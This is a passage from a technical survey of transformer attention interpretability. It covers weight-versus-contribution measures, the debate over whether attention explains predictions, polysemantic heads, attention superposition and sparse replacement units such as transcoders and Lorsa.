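The way heads connect can also affect readability, even if their number stays the same. Kerce and Fox tested how often each head attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun refers to. When they kept the heads' values and outputs completely separate, one head did so in 48.3% of cases. With ordinary connections, several heads reached only 25 to 30%.

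Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used many narrow heads, mostly of width 16, in OpenAI models trained on Python code. They write that small heads "anecdotally" seemed more likely to have a single function, but report no comparison across head widths. They did measure the effect of forcing most of the model's weights to be zero. In the resulting models, the parts needed for a simple task, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

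## Does an attention pattern show what a head contributes?

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not how much each position adds to the residual stream. The head multiplies every weight by a vector, so a large weight on a short vector can matter less than a small weight on a long one. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head's value and output matrices produce from position *j*, the head writes

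$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

and position *j* contributes a vector of length $a_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to one whose vector has length 2. The first position contributes 0.09 and the second 0.2. Someone reading the pattern would think the first position nine times as important, although it contributes less than half as much.

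Attention sinks that switch a head off are the extreme case of a mismatch between weight and contribution, because they receive large attention weights but add little to the head's output. Su and colleagues treat this mismatch as the essential property of a sink, since a useful position could also receive a large weight.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Periods, commas and the separator token that BERT places after each paragraph received large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely offset each other, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

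Vector lengths typically differed from a head's average by about 22%, so raw weights are often a reasonable rough guide among ordinary words. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but its weights were almost unrelated to word frequency, so a person looking only at patterns would miss this difference. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) also reports that positions with little weight can have very long value vectors.

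The direction of a contribution matters as well as its length. Suppose three positions contribute (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.3). The first two contributions are the longest, but they cancel, so the head's output is (0, 0.3). Measuring how far each contribution extends in the direction of the total attributes the whole output to the third position.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) compares such measures by removing tokens. Removing the tokens that a good measure ranks highest should damage the model's predictions, and keeping only those tokens should preserve them. Raw attention weights did worst on every task. Multiplying them by the lengths of the values helped, and taking direction into account helped most.

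Even a measure that includes direction cannot predict every effect of removing a contribution. In the example, the first position scores zero on such a measure, but removing its contribution would change the output from (0, 0.3) to (−1, 0.3).

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with the largest weights were responsible for a prediction. In most of their models, none of which were transformers, a recurrent network read the text in both directions, and a single attention layer averaged the network's states into one vector for the final decision.

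Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would change the prediction. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets for the recurrent models, but from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that processed each word separately. They suspected that recurrence caused the difference, since a recurrent model's state at each word can also contain information about other words.

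Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance. But gradients and the effects of deleting words generally agreed with each other better than attention weights agreed with either.

Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original pattern emphasized "waste" and the alternative emphasized "was", with essentially the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible. However, in a task of detecting diabetes in hospital records, changing the weights did change the prediction when the model had predicted diabetes, probably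 because a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing, but not the evidence from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, while a model has to compute its weights for every text with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

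"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training models that gave every word equal weight. On two sets of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false positives) by less than 0.01, so those tasks can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes task, however, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

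They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. Such adversarial models did exist, though their patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text. To compare the patterns, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them as fixed weights in a simple classifier that looks at each word separately. The table gives its F1 scores:

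| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights evidently pick out informative words, and on three of the four tasks the adversarial model's weights are much worse at this. But the table does not show that the original model depended on those words. On full film reviews, the adversarial model scored 0.905, about the same as the original, even though its weights were poor at picking out informative words. A recurrent model can therefore classify reviews well while attending to uninformative words, presumably because its states at those words contain information from the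 rest of the review.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and a faithful one reflects what led to the prediction. They thought attention could provide plausible explanations but warned researchers against expecting one true, faithful interpretation from it.

Later work suggests that alternative attention patterns are easier to find for some tasks than others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversarial models with different patterns for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This may be because many words in a film review can point to the same verdict, while the answer to a question may appear in only one place.

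### Different weights, same output

The early experiments mostly used recurrent models with one attention layer, so their results do not automatically apply to transformers. For transformers, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights when the input is long. They call such weights not identifiable.

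Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Adding a small multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output.

A head with values of width $d_v$ computes $d_v$ weighted sums from its $n$ weights. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent directions without affecting the output. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are always positive, so they stay positive after a small enough step in any remaining direction.

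With 128 positions and a head dimension of 64, at least 64 directions are free, or 63 if the weights must still sum to one. Narrower heads leave more directions free, as the following figures for a model of width 1,024 reading 128 tokens show:

| Heads | Head dimension | Free directions per head (at least) | If weights must sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| 32 | 32 | 96 | 95 |

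Dividing a fixed width among more heads therefore makes each head's output depend less on its exact pattern. Longer inputs reduce this dependence much more. With 32,000 positions, the pattern can change in more than 99% of directions without changing the output of even a head of width 128.

A researcher can record the weights that a head used. But when people call an attention pattern an explanation, they often mean that the head would have produced a different output if it had attended differently, and that claim is harder to support.

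The number of free directions also does not determine how far the weights can move without changing the output. With values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the first weight could be anything from 0 to 0.5. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it could only be between 0.97 and 0.985, because the other weights cannot become negative. Concentrated weights do not always have such a narrow range, though. Weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 could be replaced with 0.5, 0 and 0.5, because the middle value is the average of the other two.

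In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that a head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. The low-rank bottleneck rules out many patterns that would give the same output. They trained a one-layer classifier with keys of width 64 and constructed 1,000 alternative patterns for each film review in a sample. Every alternative needed a score table with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

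This objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's, since both require that the model could compute the alternative weights. But the experiment sampled the alternatives at random, and random patterns almost always need a high rank. It therefore cannot rule out alternatives that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that weights can still be non-unique. To address this, they made each head's values as wide as the whole model (512), which kept the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy on ten classification tasks barely fell, although the wider values also added parameters.

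Brunner and colleagues instead proposed subtracting the part of a pattern that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the large peak of attention on separators in the middle layers, which is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for separators. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) also found that effective attention was less associated with separators than the full pattern was, and that it could lead to different conclusions about what BERT was doing.

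Effective attention is harder to read than an ordinary pattern, because its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a version whose weights sum to one and claims that they are never negative. That claim is false, since for the values 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method gives weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

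### Why averaging over heads misleads

A model with many heads has many patterns, and people often average them to get a single picture. This ignores the fact that each head has its own value and output matrices. The layer actually writes

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j)\Big)$$

where *h* runs over the heads. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. The average pattern treats the positions equally. But if the first head's vectors all have length 5, the second head's have length 0.1, and all point the same way, the first position contributes 4.02 and the second 1.08. If the two heads wrote in opposite directions, their contributions would partly cancel, which the average pattern would not show either.

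Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary in a German-to-English translation model. They used each to predict which German word corresponds to each English word, and checked the predictions against human alignments. In the best layer, adding up the heads' weights gave an error rate of 29.8%, and measuring the length of their summed vectors gave 25.0%. The choice of layer mattered much more, since the averages over all layers were 68.5% and 60.4%.

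Averaging also makes negative results hard to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it did not. The weights on "Do not" were the same in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so a few heads might have attended differently. Heads could also have attended to the same words but written different vectors.

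The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model that Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the averaging problem by giving all heads in a layer the same values. Each head still has its own queries and keys, and the layer averages the results of its *H* heads:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j \Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_h a^h_{ij}\Big) v_j$$

The average pattern now contains exactly the weights that the layer applies to its values, so a person can read one pattern instead of *H*, for example to see which past days a forecast draws on. It still does not show the lengths of the value vectors.

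Because the heads share values in this design, they can no longer extract different information from the same position. The design also removes a second head's advantage in computing XOR with a linear readout, at least if the heads ignore position. Shared values make the layer easier to interpret partly because they make it behave more like a single head.

### What does a position stand for in later layers?

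People usually label the positions in an attention pattern with the words of the text. After the first layer, though, the vector at a position also contains information from other words. An induction head relies on such information, but its pattern does not show which earlier head supplied it.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT. After the first layer, the input token at a position contributed a median of 30.6% to the vector at that position. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

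The labels are still partly meaningful. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so a share of 10.7% is about six times an equal share. A learned linear map could also identify the original token from 93% of the vectors in the last layer. A pattern in a late layer can therefore show which position a head attends to, but the head may be using information that came from other positions.

### Testing what a pattern suggests

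Researchers can test a reading of an attention pattern by changing the model and measuring what happens. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers moved towards such tests and came to treat pictures of attention mainly as a source of hypotheses. Some hypotheses pass, including the one about induction heads, which Crosbie and Shutova tested by blocking only the heads' attention pattern on letter tasks.

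In other cases, an input's weight is very different from its effect on the output. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a model that uses weights to combine the outputs of earlier layers, rather than information from different positions. In its feed-forward layers, the current block of layers received 60% of the weight, but removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by only 1.25. The original token embeddings received less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38.

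Interventions also need controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less confident, so researchers should measure probabilities too. The study ranked 144 heads by the effect of removing each one, then tested the top five on new data. Removing these heads did more damage than removing randomly chosen heads or heads from the same layers, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust. A well-controlled ablation can thus show that a head matters without confirming the job its pattern suggests.

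## Is a single head the right unit to interpret?

Some attention heads have several unrelated functions, though researchers who test what a head does usually assume it has only one. Several heads may also share a function so thoroughly that none of them shows it clearly. In either case, studying heads one at a time gives a misleading picture of the model.

Both possibilities come up in a study of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for viewing a head's attention across a broad sample of text, instead of on prompts written for one task. The tool also breaks each score down by features, which are directions in the residual stream that stand for something a person can describe, such as "the current token is a newline". If $f_a$ is the strength of feature *a* at the query position and $g_b$ is the strength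 of feature *b* at the key position, the score is roughly

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\; g_b(x_j)\; (q_a \cdot k_b)$$

where $q_a$ is the query that feature *a* produces and $k_b$ is the key that feature *b* produces. The largest terms identify the pairs of features that account for the attention.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

The easiest of the four heads to explain is an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would find no match, because "gleam" has not occurred before. This head finds one because its query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit then reads a newline and makes a newline more likely. Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match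 words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Such heads are hard to find with the usual induction score, which counts only exact repeats of a token.

Earlier work had shown that another head helps the model keep track of the width of a line, so that it can break lines in the right place. On ordinary text, this line-width head does three things:

| Behavior | Attends from | Attends to |
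|---|---|---|
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | a newline | an earlier newline |

The first two behaviors arise because the model splits these years and words into two tokens. The team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they vary most, to check whether the head treats the three cases differently. The three behaviors formed separate clusters in every plot. Such plots can mislead because they leave out most directions, but here they agree with the evidence from the tokens.

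This behavior is simple, but it has a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature scores had suggested. The head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, even though the model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. The team found this by trying every year in a fixed prompt.

The answer-selection head was known for attending to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but none of the ordinary-text examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified a text's sentiment and when it continued a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it to a position where the model was about to use it. But the features involved were completely different from task to task, so the head could have one broad behavior or many narrow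 ones that look alike.

To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that produced similar keys. They found features that mark other kinds of relevant content, although these point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. When they did the same with a feature for years in the line-width head, they found only other features for years. The answer-selection head therefore seems to treat many kinds of relevance alike. The team's best guess is that this head has a single behavior, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

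The last head attends mostly between places, people and sports teams, often to the one that does not fit. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. The team wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all five are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

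The head's queries and keys explain this result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 between the head's queries and keys. For cities in other countries, the query-key average is 0.01. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, which leaves more of the softmax weight for the foreign city.

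The rule is much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight was 0.27 when they used the 51 other African countries instead. Someone looking only at the attention pattern would see the head attending to a meaningless word. Many other examples did not clearly follow the rule, and some had nothing to do with places, so they think they have explained only part of what this head does.

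### How many heads have several jobs?

A head with several unrelated behaviors is called polysemantic. Four selected heads cannot show how common such heads are, and the team chose the line-width head because its behaviors were easy to separate. Researchers had already described a polysemantic head in 2023, in a small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers. At some positions it attended to the last few tokens, and at others it worked as an induction head. At the start of an indented line of code, it attended to an earlier, more deeply indented line.

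They tested each behavior by redirecting the head's attention to the start token at the one position where the behavior should matter. The accuracy of the model's top prediction fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation and from 100% to 80% for recent tokens. All three behaviors therefore mattered to the model's predictions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of just a few of them. The team applied it to the results of all heads in a layer, stacked into one vector *z*:

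$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *b* is a fixed vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $f_i$ is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any given position. Each direction has one slice per head, and the length of a slice shows how much of the feature comes from that head. If a feature has slices of length 3 and 1 for two heads and zero for the rest, 75% of it comes from the first head.

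For each head, they looked at the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. A head in the eleventh layer copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete web addresses. Removing this head affected the loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

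The 90% figure depends on what counts as a separate task. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku would probably look polysemantic if judged by its strongest features, since multiple-choice questions, sentiment and dialogue seem unrelated. These tasks appeared to have something in common only after a closer look at the head's keys. Kissane and colleagues also judged the features by eye, and ten features may not represent everything a head does.

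A polysemantic head can still be understandable. The inspection of GPT-2 Small found several describable roles for each of many heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites that inspection as a failure to interpret more than 90% of the model's heads, including these.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that almost every head in Mistral-7B spreads its attention broadly, which also suggests that individual heads mix several behaviors. But the paper's categories mostly describe where a token is, and a head with a single behavior may attend to tokens at many different distances.

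### Why a head can be polysemantic on its own

Neurons in feed-forward layers can be polysemantic too, but with different consequences. A neuron's output is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector. Suppose a neuron with the vector (1, 0) responds equally to academic citations and Korean text. It adds (1, 0) to the residual stream in both cases, so later layers need other neurons to tell the cases apart. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons.

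A head can write many different vectors, because its values usually have 64 or more dimensions. It could add (1, 0) when it links the two parts of a year and (0, 1) when it links the two parts of a word. Later layers could then distinguish the two cases using this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition. They have not determined which is true of the line-width head.

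Without superposition, it should be possible to divide one head into several simpler heads and ignore the rest of the layer. Luger and colleagues suggest doing this for the line-width head, though they had not tried it. They would find weights for three heads that each have one of its behaviors, then check whether the three together reproduce its output.

### How heads could share a behavior

Superposition across heads is called attention superposition. A small example shows how it could work. Because a single head writes the same thing whenever it attends to "keep", it cannot produce the right endings for "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps". Two heads can produce all three if each attends to "keep" from only two of the words "in", "at" and "under" and otherwise adds nothing. Suppose that whenever head 1 attends to "keep", it changes the logits of "mind", "bay" and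 "wraps" by 2, −2 and 1, and that head 2 changes them by −2, 2 and 1:

| Current word | Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | head 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| at | head 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| under | both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model predicts "wraps" after "under", although neither head favors "wraps" by itself. Removing head 2 would make the model predict "mind" instead. Studying either head alone would not reveal the third phrase.

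It is debatable whether such examples are true superposition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* recounts the objection that an earlier toy model divided the work so neatly between its two heads that it was closer to building a complex feature out of simple ones. The paper proposes that superposition arises instead when a model has to compute a nonlinear function of several earlier tokens while the current token stays the same. Parity is such a function. Although the one-layer model was trained on modular addition rather than parity, a linear readout could recover parity far better from its heads' combined output than from any single head. But toy models show only that attention superposition can happen.

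### Does it happen in language models?

The strongest evidence that it does comes from a comparison that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic. They trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer using a large number of simple features. Each feature reads one number at every position, moves it with an attention pattern, and writes a fixed vector where it arrives. The feature's pattern is a weighted sum of the original heads' patterns:

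$$a^{\text{feature}}_{ij} = \sum_h w_h\, a^h_{ij}$$

The weights $w_h$ are learned separately for each feature and can be negative. If every behavior belonged to a single head, restricting each feature to one head should do little harm. In tests on an 18-layer transformer, this restriction usually meant the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

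The team took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition and asked readers to treat the update as preliminary. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. If two induction heads both copy the same word, one feature that spans both heads can capture the copying, whereas single-head features would need two. That alone would double the number of features, even if each head were perfectly readable. Duplication does not explain why the single-head features were harder to interpret. Polysemantic heads are another possible cause of that difficulty, because a feature that can subtract one head's pattern from another's can remove attention that belongs to an unrelated behavior.

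The same update reports evidence that behaviors extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the values of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders did to reach the same error. But the team had chosen those layers because they contained the model's clearest induction heads, so similar heads in both layers could explain much of the reduction.

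A year later, Luger and colleagues, including several members of the same team, wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They were looking for a behavior that is hard to understand in any one head but clear when a few are viewed together. The two statements are compatible because a statistical comparison can suggest that sharing is common without identifying a case.

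Other reported cases do not meet this standard either. He et al. found that about 25% of the small attention units they extracted from a language model were spread over several of its heads. One of these units predicts "you" by induction, with two heads contributing almost equally. But both are recognizable induction heads, so the behavior is visible in either head alone.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple parts that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the parts so that the model could do without most of them on any given input. In the second layer, which has six heads, none of the query or key parts they found lay entirely within one head.

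One query part and one key part together produce attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly, while removing other query parts had no visible effect. The heads seemed to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, so the model may use several heads because one could not carry it all.

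This is good evidence that one mechanism can control several heads. But one of the heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so a person could easily have found the behavior by looking at that head. Bushnaq and colleagues do not call this attention superposition, because they reserve that term for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads. Their division of the model into parts is also incomplete. Keeping only the parts identified as important for each input raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

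*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 study, trained transformers on artificial sequences to avoid the uncertainty about what a language model is computing. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, so the correct computation for each factor is known. Some heads specialized in one factor, others jointly handled one, and others contributed to several. Correct predictions require only that the heads' contributions add up to the right total, so individual heads can look meaningless even when the layer as a whole does exactly what the theory predicts. How training divides the computation among heads depends partly on how many there are.

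### Replacing heads with smaller units

If heads are the wrong units, researchers need better ones. Three methods replace the heads of a layer with thousands of smaller units, of which only a few are active at a time. In all three, each unit writes in a single direction, but the methods obtain their attention patterns differently:

| Method | Where a unit's attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|
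| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | It has none, because it describes the result after attention |
| Multi-token transcoder | A learned mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New queries and keys, which a group of units shares |

Sparse autoencoders have produced mostly interpretable units. Kissane and colleagues judged 80% of a sample of features in GPT-2 Small to be interpretable, and 66% in one layer of the larger Gemma-2B. In GPT-2 Small, replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it preserved 76 to 99% of the layer's reduction in loss, depending on the layer.

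The features also helped explain why GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in its sixth layer, which look redundant in a standard test but respond to different patterns. Most features of one head involved repeats of at least two tokens, such as completing A B C … A B with C. To test this without the autoencoder, the team took real examples of such repeats and changed the first repeated token, so that only one still matched. The average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for this head, but was still 0.43 for the other.

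In the task with Mary and John, the features suggested that the model records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". When the prompts that supplied the induction layers' outputs used "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept only 43% of its preference for the right name. When those prompts instead had different names and added text, but kept each name on the same side of "and", it kept 93%. Researchers who had studied the same heads directly had not worked out what this signal was.

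Multi-token transcoders also show where each feature reads from. Jermyn and colleagues found one feature that attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be reversed, and changes sign once the reversal has happened. Many induction features used nearly the same mixture of heads, so the method can also rediscover familiar groups of heads.

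Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, goes further by learning new attention patterns. He et al. replaced the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active for each token. When the model processes "36+62=", three units retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. An ordinary attention pattern could show that the model attends to 36, but not that it identifies the number from these three properties.

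The team had a language model score how understandable Lorsa units and sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M would be to people. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa scored clearly higher in six and clearly lower in three. A later version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes induction units that match characters within tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa units with units for the feed-forward layers, so users can trace both kinds of computation in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

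Lorsa's units are smaller, but it uses eight times as many parameters per layer as the attention it replaces, and most of its units are never active. He and colleagues also looked for Lorsa units that work together across layers, as a previous-token head and an induction head do, but found none.

### What the smaller units leave unexplained

Some behaviors may not divide naturally into units that write in one direction. An induction head can copy almost any token, which requires many directions. The methods split this one behavior into many units. For example, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the type "this particular token comes next by induction". Luger and colleagues think such behaviors may be easier to understand as a whole. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size by grouping features that use the same mixture of heads, but the groups ranged smoothly from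 small to large.

Where a head attends may also depend on many dimensions of its queries and keys. If queries and keys had only one dimension, every positive query would score the largest key highest, regardless of which token was the right match.

Attempts to use simpler queries and keys have lost accuracy. Lorsa became much less accurate when He and colleagues made its queries and keys narrower than those in the original heads, so they kept the full width and let groups of units share the same queries and keys. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. They could not match the original patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features, and about 1,000 features for induction provided nearly all the benefit. They suspect that the approach itself is too limited. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviors need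 only two to six dimensions, but some may need nearly the full width of a head.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains individual cases of attention by dividing the matrices of known heads into components that respond to recognizable inputs. In the task with Mary and John, one head attends from the second "John" to the first. Components that respond mainly to "John" contributed most to this attention, and ablating them suppressed it. A later head attends from "to" back to "John" largely because one component responds to prepositions and another to names, especially names that occur second.

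Explaining the score for one pair of positions still leaves out the competition that softmax creates between positions. Suppose a head should attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B. It can do this by scoring A at 10, B at 6 and 40 other positions at 0. B then gets 91% of the weight when A is absent but about 2% when A is present, although B's score is the same in both cases. Any method that explains each score separately would miss this rule, and Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads use such rules.
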